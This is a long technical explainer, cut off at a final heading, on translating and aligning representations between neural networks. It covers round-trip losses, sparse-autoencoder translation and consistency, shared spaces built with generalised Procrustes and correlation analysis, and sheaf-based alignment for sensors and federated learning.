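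The counterexample concerns the training objective. Brito and colleagues don't claim that their network learned such a solution, but their measurements show the same kind of failure. One format contained the full movement data and the other mainly joint rotations. For the first format's decoder, a round-trip penalty reduced the average error in joint positions from about 43 to 33 millimetres on that format's own codes, but raised it from 199–222 to 434–510 millimetres on the other format's codes. The penalty also made the two formats' code distributions less alike.

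### How translators hide detail

A correct translation can also fail the round-trip test. Suppose A records shape and colour, which contribute equally to the variance of its vectors, and B records only shape. The correct translation drops the colour. If colour is unrelated to shape, no map back can restore it, so the round-trip R² is at most 0.5. Training on round trips penalises this translation and favours translations that carry the colour through B's space in some other form.

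CycleGAN, the image translator in which Chu and colleagues found hidden detail, had this problem because street maps omit much of what aerial photographs show. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced CycleGAN, added the round-trip loss because discriminators alone would accept any reassignment of source pictures to target pictures.

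A toy example shows how little space the hidden detail takes. Suppose a photograph records a road width of 7 and a roof shade of 4, while a map has room for only one number. The translator can output 7.004. Someone who reads the map to one decimal place sees a road width of 7, but the return translator can recover the shade from the third decimal place. Adding noise of about 0.01 to the number destroys the shade but hardly changes the road width.

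Chu and colleagues made the hidden signal visible by amplifying the contrast in areas of the generated maps that looked blank. They also edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one change to a different map didn't reliably produce a tree.

The hidden channel also made the return translator easy to manipulate. Chu and colleagues could make it produce a photograph of their choice by faintly altering almost any map. The necessary alteration shrank during training, which suggests that the return translator was becoming more sensitive to the hidden signal as the photo-to-map translator learned to write it. They proposed giving the maps an extra channel for the leftover detail, so that it wouldn't have to be hidden in the visible picture.

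Activation vectors also have spare decimal places. An easy test for hidden detail would be to round a translated vector, or add slight noise to it, before translating it back. If the round trip then fails, the translation probably stored information in variations too small to affect B's later layers much.

### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues tested several kinds of agreement on sparse autoencoders. In their setup, each model has its own encoder E and decoder D. For an input that gives the vectors a and b, they distinguish

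translation: D_B(E_A(a)) = b

concept consistency: E_A(a) = E_B(b)

Translation means B's decoder can rebuild B's vector from the features A's encoder found. Concept consistency means both encoders activate the same features by the same amounts. Each property can hold for every input or only in distribution, in which case the two sides have the same statistics but the right items may not match.

For individual inputs, consistency implies translation if each autoencoder reconstructs its own model's vectors perfectly. B's decoder then gives b for B's feature list, so it also gives b for A's list if the two lists are equal. The converse also requires that B's decoder never give the same output for two different lists. Otherwise, it could give b for both lists even though they differ.

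Sparse autoencoders usually violate that last condition. The dictionaries in the main experiments had eight features per dimension, so many lists produce the same vector. Requiring the lists to be sparse rules out most of these duplicates but not all. Suppose A's encoder has learned "dog" as feature 12 and B's has learned it as feature 40. Training for translation can add a dog direction to B's decoder as feature 12. A's "dog" feature then translates correctly, but B's encoder still uses feature 40. Dhimoila and colleagues argue that training can get stuck in this state because any gradual move to a common number would first increase the loss.

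Two of their synthetic experiments fit this explanation. With 3,072 features for at most 384 dimensions, training for translation gave a translation score of 0.99 and a consistency score of 0.00. A smaller experiment used 32 or 56 features for 64 dimensions, so a decoder can give every list its own output. In that experiment, training for translation placed 97.5 percent of the shared factors at the same number in both dictionaries. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

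### Training for one property and measuring both

The main experiments used ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the same vision models Thasarathan and colleagues used, on 1.2 million ImageNet images. The translation score averages five measures. The first two are the R² of the translated vectors and how much of the receiving model's performance survives when they replace its own vectors. The other three test whether probes and interventions designed for one model work in the other. The consistency score averages three similar tests applied directly to the features. For example, if a few of A's features identify a class of object, the same-numbered features in B should identify it too.

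| Training added to reconstruction | R² of translated vectors | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Round trips | Not reported | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| Translation, all pairs | 0.47 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency, all pairs | 0.00 | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both, all pairs | 0.47 | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, in distribution only | 0.00 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both, in distribution and on 1% of pairs | 0.42 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
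| Both, in distribution and on 0.1% of pairs | 0.41 | 0.602 | 0.544 |

Each objective mostly improved only its own score. A translation score of 0.140 is effectively zero, since dictionaries with no alignment training get 0.137. A score of 0.728 combines an R² of 0.47 with a performance measure that can exceed 1 and reached 1.19 here, so it doesn't mean that 73 percent of the content survives translation.

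In the consistency-only experiment, translated vectors had an R² of 0, while B's own reconstructions had an R² of 0.83. Identical features would have made the two equally accurate, so the features must have differed greatly despite the consistency loss. One possible reason is that shrinking the features lowers this loss without aligning them. Dividing all activations by ten and multiplying the decoder's vectors by ten leaves every reconstruction unchanged but cuts the squared difference between the features by a factor of 100. Dhimoila and colleagues identify a similar loophole in their linear analysis, where shrinking both codes to zero satisfies the consistency loss perfectly.

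The score of 0.602 also has a problem. In that run, probes on the features scored 0 within each model but 0.46 when transferred to another model. A probe that fails on the model it was designed for shouldn't work on a different one, so at least one of these figures is doubtful.

The same general pattern appeared between the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training for translation gave scores of 0.66 for translation and 0.31 for consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.23 and 0.67.

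Training on round trips produced no useful alignment, and round-trip scores were misleading in both directions. The round-trip R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for every dictionary except the one trained only for translation, where it was 0.121, so even dictionaries with no alignment training had good round trips. A round trip can succeed even when the two systems' features don't match. Suppose feature 12 stands for dogs in A and boats in B. B's decoder turns A's dog into a boat, B's encoder encodes the boat as feature 12, and A's decoder turns feature 12 back into a dog. The translation-trained dictionary's low score may come from the combined errors of two imperfect translations.

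### How many pairs are enough?

Dhimoila and colleagues' Coupled SAE, or CoSAE, adds no new architecture. Its training combines reconstruction with both kinds of agreement, on individual inputs where the data are paired and in distribution where they are not. With 1 percent of the data paired, it translated as well as it did with all the data paired, and its consistency score was higher. A small number of pairs alone gave high scores, and adding distribution matching raised the results to the level of full supervision.

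One percent of 1.2 million pictures is still about 12,000 pairs. With about 1,200, the vision scores fell noticeably. Between the two language models, 0.1 percent of 50 million tokens, or about 50,000 pairs, was enough for scores of 0.72 and 0.75. Brito and colleagues needed far fewer pairs in their small movement model. Training on 64 paired clips raised direct retrieval from below 2 percent to 88–90 percent, although decoding one format's codes with the other's decoder still gave errors of 74 to 80 millimetres.

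*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* studies the case where a smooth, invertible map generates one set of data from the other. Models with private content don't satisfy that condition.

Dhimoila and colleagues' results show that one method of matching distributions failed on the models they tested, not that those models' distributions lack the information needed for translation. Their conclusion that purely unsupervised objectives fail on real embeddings is too broad, because mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP found accurate translations between text encoders without any pairs. Those methods search explicitly for matching landmarks, whereas the CoSAE compares one-dimensional projections of the two sets of embeddings while it trains. This comparison worked as well as pairs on synthetic data built to fit the theory.

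### Crosscoders without the shared code

Dhimoila and colleagues found that concept consistency disappeared when they evaluated each of a crosscoder's encoders alone. A crosscoder appears to guarantee this consistency because it adds its encoders' outputs to form a single list of features.

| Method | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, shared code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
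| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| CoSAE, 1% of pairs | 0.732 | 0.795 |

With the shared code, A's features already contain information from B's vector, so rebuilding B from them isn't a translation from A alone. The two models also have identical features by construction, so a probe gives the same answer for both, and the consistency score of 0.794 reflects how useful those features are rather than how well the encoders agree. This isn't a problem when comparing two models on text that both have processed, but a crosscoder can't replace a translator when only one model's vector is available.

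The CoSAE matched the Universal Sparse Autoencoder on translation and did much better on consistency, but it was trained directly for both properties. A test outside the benchmark gives some independent support. Dhimoila and colleagues trained a CoSAE between DINOv2 and a text encoder, then used the translated picture vectors to classify ImageNet pictures without training on their labels. The CoSAE matched the accuracy that Maniparambil and colleagues had reported for ordinary neural networks in the same role.

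### Can people see the agreement?

Eight volunteers, recruited from the researchers' colleagues and relatives, completed 2,063 trials to test whether the benchmark corresponds to anything people can recognise. Each trial showed the pictures that most strongly activated one feature in one model. The volunteer then chose which of two other sets of pictures was more similar. Both sets were for features in another model, one for the feature with the same number and the other for a random feature.

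Volunteers chose the same-numbered feature 51.7 percent of the time for dictionaries without alignment training, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 58.6 percent for CoSAE features that identified a class well in one model but failed to transfer, and 66.5 percent for those that transferred well. The differences remained after statistical adjustment for variation between volunteers and between features.

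The ranking supports the benchmark, but 66.5 percent is low for features the researchers selected because they transferred almost perfectly. If volunteers either recognised the match or guessed, they recognised it in only about a third of these trials. A feature can evidently help identify the same class in two models without responding to pictures that look alike to a person. Dhimoila and colleagues say the study doesn't validate every part of the benchmark or show that the features have the right meaning.

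### Does translation training erase private content?

There is no list of the concepts that real models share, so Dhimoila and colleagues generated data with known factors. Each of two views contained 32 factors, four of which were active in any example. In the most informative condition, the views shared eight factors, and the other 24 in each view were unique to that view. The dictionaries had 56 features, enough for every factor in either view to have its own.

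| Training | R² for own view | Private factors recovered | Shared factors at the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.994 | 100% | 2.5% |
| With consistency | 0.994 | 100% | 10% |
| With translation | 0.847 | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| With matching in distribution | 0.954 | 100% | 5% |
| All objectives | 0.809 | 98.8% | 97.5% |

Training for translation aligned the shared factors and kept nearly all the private ones, so enforced agreement doesn't have to delete private content. It did make reconstruction less accurate. The R² stayed near 0.98 when the views shared all their factors or none, so the loss came from having both shared and private factors. A factor counted as recovered if some feature's activation had a correlation of at least 0.8 with it, so private factors could become less precise and still be counted. In the vision dictionaries, training for translation also lowered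 the R² for reconstructing each model's own vectors, from 0.84 to 0.72, and the CoSAE with 1 percent of pairs had 0.67. The language dictionaries didn't lose accuracy in this way.

Matching feature numbers also didn't guarantee matching effects. Dhimoila and colleagues changed one shared factor in one view, passed the change through the dictionaries trained with all objectives, and compared the result with that factor's true direction in the other view. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.4, even though at least 95 percent of the shared factors had matching feature numbers.

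This experiment favours the method because the factors combine linearly, the private factors of the two views are independent, and the dictionaries are large enough to represent every factor. In real models, private content may be correlated with shared content, and an encoder could then learn to predict B's private content from A's vector. Dhimoila and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't explicitly represent what is private to one model, and that they tested only a limited range of models and datasets.

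### When round trips are useful

A round-trip loss links the two directions of translation. Suppose A and B each have four points, and each direction matches them one to one. Each direction has 24 possible matchings, which gives 576 combinations. Requiring perfect round trips leaves 24 combinations, one for each matching from A to B. The loss can't distinguish the correct combination from the other 23, but any other evidence about one direction now applies to the other as well, so three known pairs would determine both directions.

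Limits on what the networks can compute may supply some of that evidence. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* concludes that round trips and matching distributions can't by themselves explain the success of unpaired image translation, and that the explanation must include the set of functions the networks can represent. It may be easy to train a network to redraw photographs in another style but hard to train it to map each one to an unrelated scene. In vec2vec, the round-trip loss was likewise useful alongside a loss that preserved geometry.

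Penalizing round-trip errors also discourages a model from discarding information, which helps if someone fits a map afterwards. In Brito and colleagues' model, a rotation fitted on paired movements found the right match 79 to 83 percent of the time without the round-trip penalty and 94 to 95 percent of the time with it. Decoding error after fitting was also lower. In one run with the penalty, a fitted linear map reduced the error in decoding the other format's codes from 497 to 82 millimetres, while the same correction left an error of 92 millimetres in a model trained without the penalty.

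A round trip is a more informative check on a finished translation when the fitting didn't force it to succeed. Gupta and colleagues, for example, fitted the rotation in each direction separately. Even then, if the return map reverses an error in the first translation, only true pairs can reveal it.

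## What is lost when many systems must share one space?

With three or more systems, separately fitted translations can contradict one another. Translating from B to C directly may give a different vector from going through A, even when every map is the best one for its pair. Suppose three systems represent the same two inputs in two dimensions:

| System | Vector for input 1 | Vector for input 2 |
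|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (1.73, 0) | (0, 1) |

The best rotation between A and B is zero degrees, because A's vector for input 2 has zero length and the two systems' vectors for input 1 already point the same way. The same is true of A and C. But B places both inputs at (1, 0) and C places them in perpendicular directions, so the best rotation from B to C is a compromise of 30 degrees. Translating directly from B to C takes B's vector (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), while translating through A leaves it at (1, 0).

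The routes disagree because each pair of systems weights the inputs differently, so each fit is a different compromise. Gupta and colleagues found that their rotations nearly agreed anyway, but pairwise fitting doesn't ensure this. Ten systems need 45 rotations, which form 120 triangles, and two routes can disagree in any triangle.

### Rotating every system into one space

Generalised Procrustes analysis removes the contradiction by fitting one rotation per system into a shared space, much as Dery and colleagues' adapters do for caches. Let Xₘ hold system m's vectors, one input per row. The method looks for orthogonal matrices Qₘ and a consensus G that minimise

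Σ ‖XₘQₘ − G‖²,

where the sum runs over all the systems. The procedure is:

1. Run the same inputs through every system, subtract each system's average vector, and bring all the vectors to the same number of dimensions.
2. Take one system's vectors as the first version of G.
3. Rotate each system towards G with the two-system Procrustes formula.
4. Replace G with the average of the rotated vectors.
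5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

Neither of the repeated steps can raise the error. The system chosen in step 2 is only a starting point, because step 3 rotates it along with the others.

A translation from A to B rotates A's vector x into the shared space and then undoes B's rotation, which gives xQ_AQ_Bᵀ. Continuing to C gives xQ_AQ_BᵀQ_BQ_Cᵀ. Since Q_BᵀQ_B is the identity, this equals xQ_AQ_Cᵀ, the direct translation from A to C. Every route gives the same result even if the translations are wrong, so agreement between routes is no longer evidence that the systems correspond.

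If only rotations are allowed in the example, the 30 degrees of contradiction are spread across the three maps. The new maps differ from the separately fitted ones by 14.5 degrees between A and B, 7.2 between B and C, and 8.3 between C and A. None of them is the best map for its pair, and the largest correction falls on the pair whose vectors give the weakest evidence about the angle. But each system's own distances and angles stay exactly the same. A shared space built from rotations discards information only if step 1 does, for example by compressing the longer vectors.

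Adding a system to a shared space requires only one new map. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* tested this by building a shared space for ten image models and adding ten more, one at a time, without changing the earlier rotations. When a linear classifier trained on one model's vectors was applied to another model's translated vectors, its accuracy averaged only 0.002 below that of a space refitted from scratch after each addition.

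### Reshaping the spaces to agree more

Rotating a system's vectors preserves all their variation, including variation that no other system shares. Suppose system A's vectors vary ten times as much with the length of a text as with its topic, and the other systems record only topic. After any rotation, length still dominates the distances between A's vectors, which makes them hard to match with other systems' vectors for the same texts.

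Generalised canonical correlation analysis allows linear maps that can stretch, shrink or drop directions. It works as follows:

1. Write each system's centred vectors as Xₘ = WₘΣₘVₘᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The columns of Wₘ describe the same inputs, but every direction now has equal spread.
2. Choose a matrix Φₘ for each system to minimise the total squared difference between WₘΦₘ and WₙΦₙ over all pairs of systems. Require that Σ ΦₘᵀΦₘ = I, since otherwise setting every Φₘ to zero would give perfect agreement.
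3. Solve this by building one large matrix from blocks. With M systems, each diagonal block is (M − 1) times the identity, and the block for systems m and n is −WₘᵀWₙ. Keep the R eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each gives one shared coordinate, and its eigenvalue is the disagreement that remains on that coordinate.
4. Map a new vector x from system m into the shared space as xVₘΣₘ⁻¹Φₘ.

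In the example, this method would equalise length and topic and then keep only topic, because length has no counterpart in the other systems. Both steps change A's geometry. Dividing by Σₘ magnifies directions in which A hardly varies, and keeping only R coordinates removes whatever the systems don't share.

*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* proposes a hybrid, geometry-corrected Procrustes alignment, which starts with the rotated space and then bends it. For each training input, it scales the systems' rotated vectors to length 1, averages them, and scales the average to length 1 to get a consensus direction c. A small neural network T then learns to move each rotated vector u towards c. Its loss is

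1 − cos(T(u), c) + λ · max(0, 1 − cos(T(u), u) − τ).

The second term penalises moving u more than a tolerance τ from its original direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the systems share one network, so it can't learn a separate correction for each.

The hybrid gives up strict path consistency, as the paper acknowledges. Translating from A to B rotates the vector into the shared space, applies T, and then undoes B's rotation. Translating the result to C applies T a second time, which may change the vector again, so going through B can give a different result from translating directly from A to C. The network's output also has length 1, so the correction discards differences in length.

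### Ten languages in one space

*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* compared these methods on transcripts of TED talks in ten languages, each with its own text encoder. The task was to take a sentence in one language and find its translation in another. Without alignment, accuracy was near zero. The table gives the fraction of sentences whose correct translation ranked first.

| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair among 10 |
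|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairwise rotations | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.430 | 0.230 |
| Generalised Procrustes | 0.572 | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Generalised correlation analysis | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.487 | 0.288 |
| Hybrid | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.314 |

Forcing all ten image and text encoders into one consistent set of rotations barely reduced accuracy. On captioned photographs, accuracy was 0.601 in the shared space and 0.602 with pairwise rotations. In five tests that matched photographs with the names of their classes, the shared space scored between 0.001 and 0.008 lower.

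Accuracy falls from three languages to ten because the larger sets contain more pairs that are hard to match, so the drop isn't evidence that sharing one space loses anything either. Accuracy with pairwise rotations falls just as steeply, even though a rotation between French and Spanish doesn't depend on how many other languages are in the set.

Higher agreement required changing the geometry. Compared with generalised Procrustes, correlation analysis scored 0.054 higher and the hybrid 0.070 higher. Ten runs of the hybrid averaged 0.502, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.500 to 0.505, so its lead over correlation analysis isn't due to one lucky run. The comparison shows that changing the geometry helps retrieval, but it doesn't show that a shared space works better than pairwise translation, because it includes no pairwise map with as much freedom as the hybrid.

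The hybrid's penalty keeps most individual vectors from moving far, but the paper found that the correction still changes the main structure of the space. Accounting for 95 percent of the variation in the rotated space for the ten languages took 518 directions before the correction and 321 after it. Across the collections tested, the 25 directions with the most variation before the correction hardly overlapped with the top 25 afterwards (at most about 0.05, where 1 would be complete overlap).

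This altered geometry can be useful. In a collection of short requests to a voice assistant, the researchers grouped sentences automatically and compared the groups with the users' actual intentions. On an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the original vectors scored 0.198, and so did the rotated ones, since rotation leaves distances unchanged. The hybrid scored 0.300. It apparently draws together sentences with the same purpose, but the test doesn't show how much else about each sentence can still be recovered. Retrieval tests don't show this either, because they compare points within the shared space and don't test whether a system could use a vector sent back into its own coordinates.

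### The untested harm to stitching

*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* argues that correlation analysis suits retrieval but harms stitching because it distorts each model's geometry. Its experiments don't test this, because they use correlation analysis only for retrieval and grouping. In the grouping test it scored 0.194, almost the same as the original vectors. The paper also uses a mild version of stitching, which transfers a linear classifier between models, as in the test of adding new models, and doesn't run translated activations through another network's later layers.

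The paper applied this classifier test to the hybrid, with mixed results. In one experiment, the shared space contained only two image models, and outline drawings replaced some of the pictures used to fit it. The table gives the average accuracy in both directions.

| Method | Half the pictures replaced | Three quarters replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rotation | 0.699 | 0.630 | 0.036 |
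| Generalised Procrustes | 0.719 | 0.670 | 0.035 |
| Hybrid | 0.643 | 0.568 | 0.015 |

The hybrid did worst because the average of two poorly matched vectors is a poor target. The first two rows should be equal, since generalised Procrustes with two systems minimises the same error as an ordinary Procrustes fit. The gap of up to 0.04 must come from an implementation detail, so differences of that size aren't strong evidence here.

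With 20 models in the space, the order reversed, with the hybrid scoring 0.643 and generalised Procrustes 0.626. The hybrid achieved this only when the researchers retrained its correction after adding new models. Changing the geometry therefore doesn't always damage a transferred classifier. The effect depends on whether the consensus reflects something the systems really share.

Adding systems to a shared space can also improve translation between two that are poorly aligned. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted two image models mostly on outline drawings, so the direct rotation between them was poor. Translation between the two steadily improved as the researchers added models fitted on ordinary photographs, because these gave each weak model a more reliable target than the other weak model.

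But a shared space exposes every member to the others' errors. The researchers built a corrected space from five image models, added a sixth, and measured how well classifiers transferred among the original five. Adding a large, capable model raised transfer accuracy by 1.47 percentage points. Adding models fitted on outline drawings lowered it by 0.23 to 0.91 points, and adding one small model fitted on ordinary photographs lowered it by 0.21. With pairwise maps, a poor sixth model would not have affected translations among the other five.

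### Five language models at different depths

Whether a single set of rotations is enough also depends on the layer. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, published in October 2026, studied five language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Four are transformers from different organisations. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier tokens. The researchers averaged each model's activations over all tokens in a short text, reduced them to 100 dimensions, and applied generalised Procrustes analysis. They then took one model's vector for a new text and looked for another model's vector for the same text among 32 candidates.

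| Layer | Shared space | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

A second set of 200 texts gave similar results at the final layer, with 0.928 for the shared space and 0.854 for the separate maps.

Sharing may not be the only reason the shared space did better than separate maps at the final layer and much worse in the middle of the network, because the two methods also use different kinds of maps. The separate maps are unrestricted matrices with up to 4.2 million entries, fitted on only 128 texts. The shared space uses rotations, which are much less likely to fit accidental patterns. That difference may explain the shared space's whole advantage at the final layer, since sharing changed accuracy by only 0.003 in the ten-language experiment, where both methods used rotations. Testing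 pairwise rotations on the same five models would have shown how much of the difference at each layer came from sharing.

The failure in the middle layers fits the same explanation. A rotation can work well only if two models arrange texts at similar distances. The correlation between the models' distances was 0.64 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers. In the transformers' middle layers, two directions also accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation. If two models stretch those directions by different amounts, a rotation can't correct the mismatch, though a general linear map can. The loss there probably comes from using rotations, and a shared space with more flexible maps might avoid it.

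The study also measured how accuracy changes when one space has to cover more kinds of text. A space fitted on eight kinds of English prose reached an accuracy of 0.90 on commands and lists, but only 0.30 on mathematical expressions (chance was 0.10). In a related test, adding computer code and other languages to the fit raised accuracy on those texts from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered it only slightly on the original eight kinds, from 0.92 to 0.90. The wider space had no clear practical use, though, because when the researchers used it to choose the best of the five models for each question, they never did better than by always choosing the strongest one.

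### Comparing systems link by link

Each pair of systems can compare states in its own space, rather than all systems sharing one. A pair's space holds only what those two systems have in common. A cellular sheaf describes this arrangement mathematically. *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (Schmid, 2025) explains sheaf theory as a way to determine when pieces that fit together locally also form a consistent whole. For example, flat maps can cover a globe piece by piece, but no single flat map can cover it without a tear.

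For a network of AI systems, a cellular sheaf has three ingredients:

- a vector space for each system, which contains its possible states
- a comparison space for each link between two systems
- a linear map from each system's space into the comparison space of each of its links, called a restriction map.

Two linked systems agree when their restriction maps send their states to the same point. A global section is a choice of one state for every system such that all the links agree at once. If zᵢ is system i's state and Fᵢₑ is its restriction map for link e, the total disagreement is

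Σ ‖Fᵢₑzᵢ − Fⱼₑzⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the links and i and j are the two systems that link e connects. Global sections are the choices for which this sum is zero.

The shared space of generalised Procrustes analysis is a special case in which all the links use the same comparison space and each system uses the same rotation for every link. Each point of the shared space gives a global section, because undoing each system's rotation turns that point into a matching set of states. When every link has its own maps, there may be far fewer global sections.

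### A loop that leaves only zero

The effect can be drastic, as with the three systems at the start of this section. Their separately fitted maps rotate by 0 degrees from A to B, 30 from B to C, and 0 from C back to A. Two linked systems agree if translating the state of one gives the state of the other.

If the systems must agree on every link, A's state determines B's, and B's determines C's. Translating C's state back to A must then give A's original state. But translating around the loop rotates that state by 30 degrees, and zero is the only two-dimensional vector that this rotation leaves unchanged. The only global section therefore sets all three states to zero. With any two of the links alone, A could be in any state.

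Something has to give way, and the designer can choose what:

| What gives way | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The maps | Each map turns by 10 degrees to close the loop. The cosine between its old and new translations is 0.985, and every state remains possible. |
| Exact agreement | The maps stay as they were. States of length 1 can miss by 10 degrees on each link, a distance of 0.17. |
| The states | The maps stay and every link agrees exactly, but all content disappears. |

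The first row divides the correction equally among the maps. Generalised Procrustes analysis divides it according to the evidence for each map, which gave corrections of 14.5, 7.2 and 8.3 degrees. Both methods make each translation slightly less accurate, but the systems' states lose nothing.

Exact agreement keeps only the components of a state that every loop of translations returns unchanged. In three dimensions, for example, a loop that rotates states leaves those along the rotation's axis unchanged, so they would survive. Maps fitted to real systems with hundreds of dimensions will contain small errors in almost every direction, so almost nothing would survive, since exact agreement rules out a mismatch of 0.3 degrees just as it does one of 30.

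Penalising disagreement instead of forbidding it avoids this, but shrinking every state then lowers the penalty without making the states any more alike. Dhimoila and colleagues found the same problem in losses for concept consistency. A system trained with such a penalty therefore needs something else to keep its states from collapsing.

### Relaxing agreement between sensors

In *SheafAlign*, Ghalkha, Tian and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks of sensors that observe the same scene. They argue that if all the sensors' encoders must share one space, the representations can keep only the task-relevant information that every sensor records. Suppose a camera records a car's shape and colour, a laser scanner its shape and distance, and a radar its distance and speed. The three sensors have no property in common, so if they must all produce the same code, that code has to be empty.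 With a separate comparison space for each linked pair, the camera and scanner can compare shapes, and the scanner and radar can compare distances.

Ghalkha and colleagues state this limit without proving it. It holds when the codes must be equal, but not for shared spaces in general. Generalised Procrustes analysis puts all the systems in one space and preserves everything in their vectors, because it brings matching vectors closer together without making them identical. The loss in the sensor example comes from requiring equality, and a looser requirement would cause less loss.

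SheafAlign trains the encoders and the restriction maps together on three losses. The first is the total disagreement across all links. The second, a contrastive loss, requires two sensors' projections of the same moment to be more similar than projections of different moments, which prevents the collapse to zero. The third trains an extra map to predict one sensor's full vector from the other's projection, so that a working sensor can stand in for a missing one. This third loss probably works against the goal of preserving private content, because a sensor's vector is easiest to predict if it omits whatever its neighbour can't observe, and training can change the encoders to omit it. Ghalkha and colleagues gave this loss a tenth of the weight of the other two.

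The SheafAlign paper compares its method with ImageBind, which aligns every type of data to a single space for images. In tests with three sensors, the paper reports accuracy for SheafAlign about 5 percent above that of the strongest competing method on two datasets. When each sensor had a 10 percent chance of dropping out, SheafAlign's accuracy was 0.87 and ImageBind's was 0.83. SheafAlign also transmitted 46 kilobytes instead of 92, because each comparison space has half as many dimensions as the original vectors.

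The experiments didn't measure private content, so these results don't show that separate comparison spaces preserved it. One of the two datasets consists of handwritten digits in three versions: the original, its edges, and a copy with inverted brightness. Inverting an image loses no information, so any advantage SheafAlign has between the original and the inverted copy can't come from content that only one of them has. A version of SheafAlign with a single comparison space and the same losses would have been a more informative baseline.

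### Relaxing agreement between separately trained models

D'Acunto, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Sheaf-Based Federated Representation Learning*, use sheaves for federated learning, in which several participants train on private data and exchange only limited information. They describe a formulation that would require the participants' representations to form a global section for every shared input. They reject it as unrealistic for systems that differ, and because it would tie all the participants' representations together and so need central coordination. Their method, published in August 2026, instead alternates between two steps:

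1. The participants run a common set of inputs, called pilots, through their encoders and send the resulting vectors to their neighbours. For each link, the Procrustes formula gives the best length-preserving map from the smaller space to the larger one.
2. Each participant adjusts its own network to do its task better and to reduce the average squared mismatch with its neighbours on the pilots.

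The maps don't have to cancel when composed around a loop. Every encoder ends by subtracting an average vector and scaling the result to length 1, so the participants can't reduce the mismatch by shrinking their vectors. In a variant, the participant that is more confident about a pilot keeps its vector nearly fixed while the other moves its vector towards it.

In each test, four image classifiers with different architectures trained on different selections of classes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten categories, their vectors had 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. The pilots were 4,096 other unlabelled pictures covering all ten categories. D'Acunto and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on its own vectors and on vectors that a neighbour had computed and translated. The table compares their method with independent training and with two methods that use a single shared space.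 ComFed projects every vector to the smallest number of dimensions in the group, while FedMuscle, as the researchers extended it, projects to the largest. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Own vectors | Received vectors, all classes | Classes only the receiver had trained on | Classes both had trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92.0 | 73.0 | 36.2 | 91.3 |
| ComFed | 91.9 | 56.9 | 8.6 | 81.0 |
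| FedMuscle | 91.9 | 73.1 | 37.8 | 90.7 |
| Link-by-link penalty | 91.6 | 79.5 | 61.2 | 88.6 |
| The same, favouring the more confident participant | 91.7 | 82.1 | 68.3 | 89.0 |

ComFed's poor results are more likely due to compression than to sharing, since FedMuscle also uses one space and did as well as independent training. On the other three datasets, the better version of the link-by-link method beat the best competing method by about 4, 5 and 15 percentage points on received vectors. None of the competing methods applies the same penalty through rotations into one shared space, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from treating each link separately.

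Most of the improvement came from classes that the sender had never trained on. A sender trained without pictures of ships is unlikely to learn to distinguish them from other things, and no translation can restore a distinction that its vectors lack. But the pilots include ships, and the penalty pulls the sender's vectors for them towards those of a receiver that recognises ships. The sender's encoder therefore learns some of the receiver's private content, so enforced agreement adds information to the representation instead of removing it.

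Pulling the networks together also caused small losses in accuracy. Accuracy on their own vectors fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which D'Acunto and colleagues treat as no difference. For classes that both sides already knew, accuracy on received vectors fell by 2.3 to 2.7 points from the 91.3 percent reached by a map fitted after independent training. On a dataset of handwritten characters, where independent training gave 99.3 percent for such classes, the penalty caused no loss.

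## What happens when the systems themselves are trained to agree?

Fitting a map between two frozen systems leaves their vectors unchanged. If the map drops the colour of a roof, the sender's vector still records it, and someone can fit a better map later. Training the systems to match changes the vectors themselves. This can add content, as when the linked image classifiers in the previous section learned about ships from a neighbour, but it can also remove content that no later map can recover.

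### Why matching favours shared content

Suppose A's code for a scene is (s, cp) and B's is (s, cq). Both systems record s, but only A records p and only B records q. The number c sets how strongly each code expresses its private factor. If p and q are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance between the codes is

E[(s − s)² + (cp − cq)²] = c²(1 + 1) = 2c².

The shared factor adds nothing to the loss at any strength. The private factors add 2 at full strength, 0.5 at half strength, and nothing only when they are absent. Minimizing a loss that measures only agreement therefore sets c, the strength of the private factors, to zero.

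Weakening a private factor doesn't necessarily destroy it. If c is 0.01, a later layer can restore the factor by multiplying it by 100, provided the code contains little noise. A learned map between the codes also reduces the pressure on private factors. The best prediction of B's code from A's is (s, 0), which leaves an error of c², all of it from q. The map can ignore p, so A can keep its private factor without increasing the error if its code has room.

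### A theorem about two sensors

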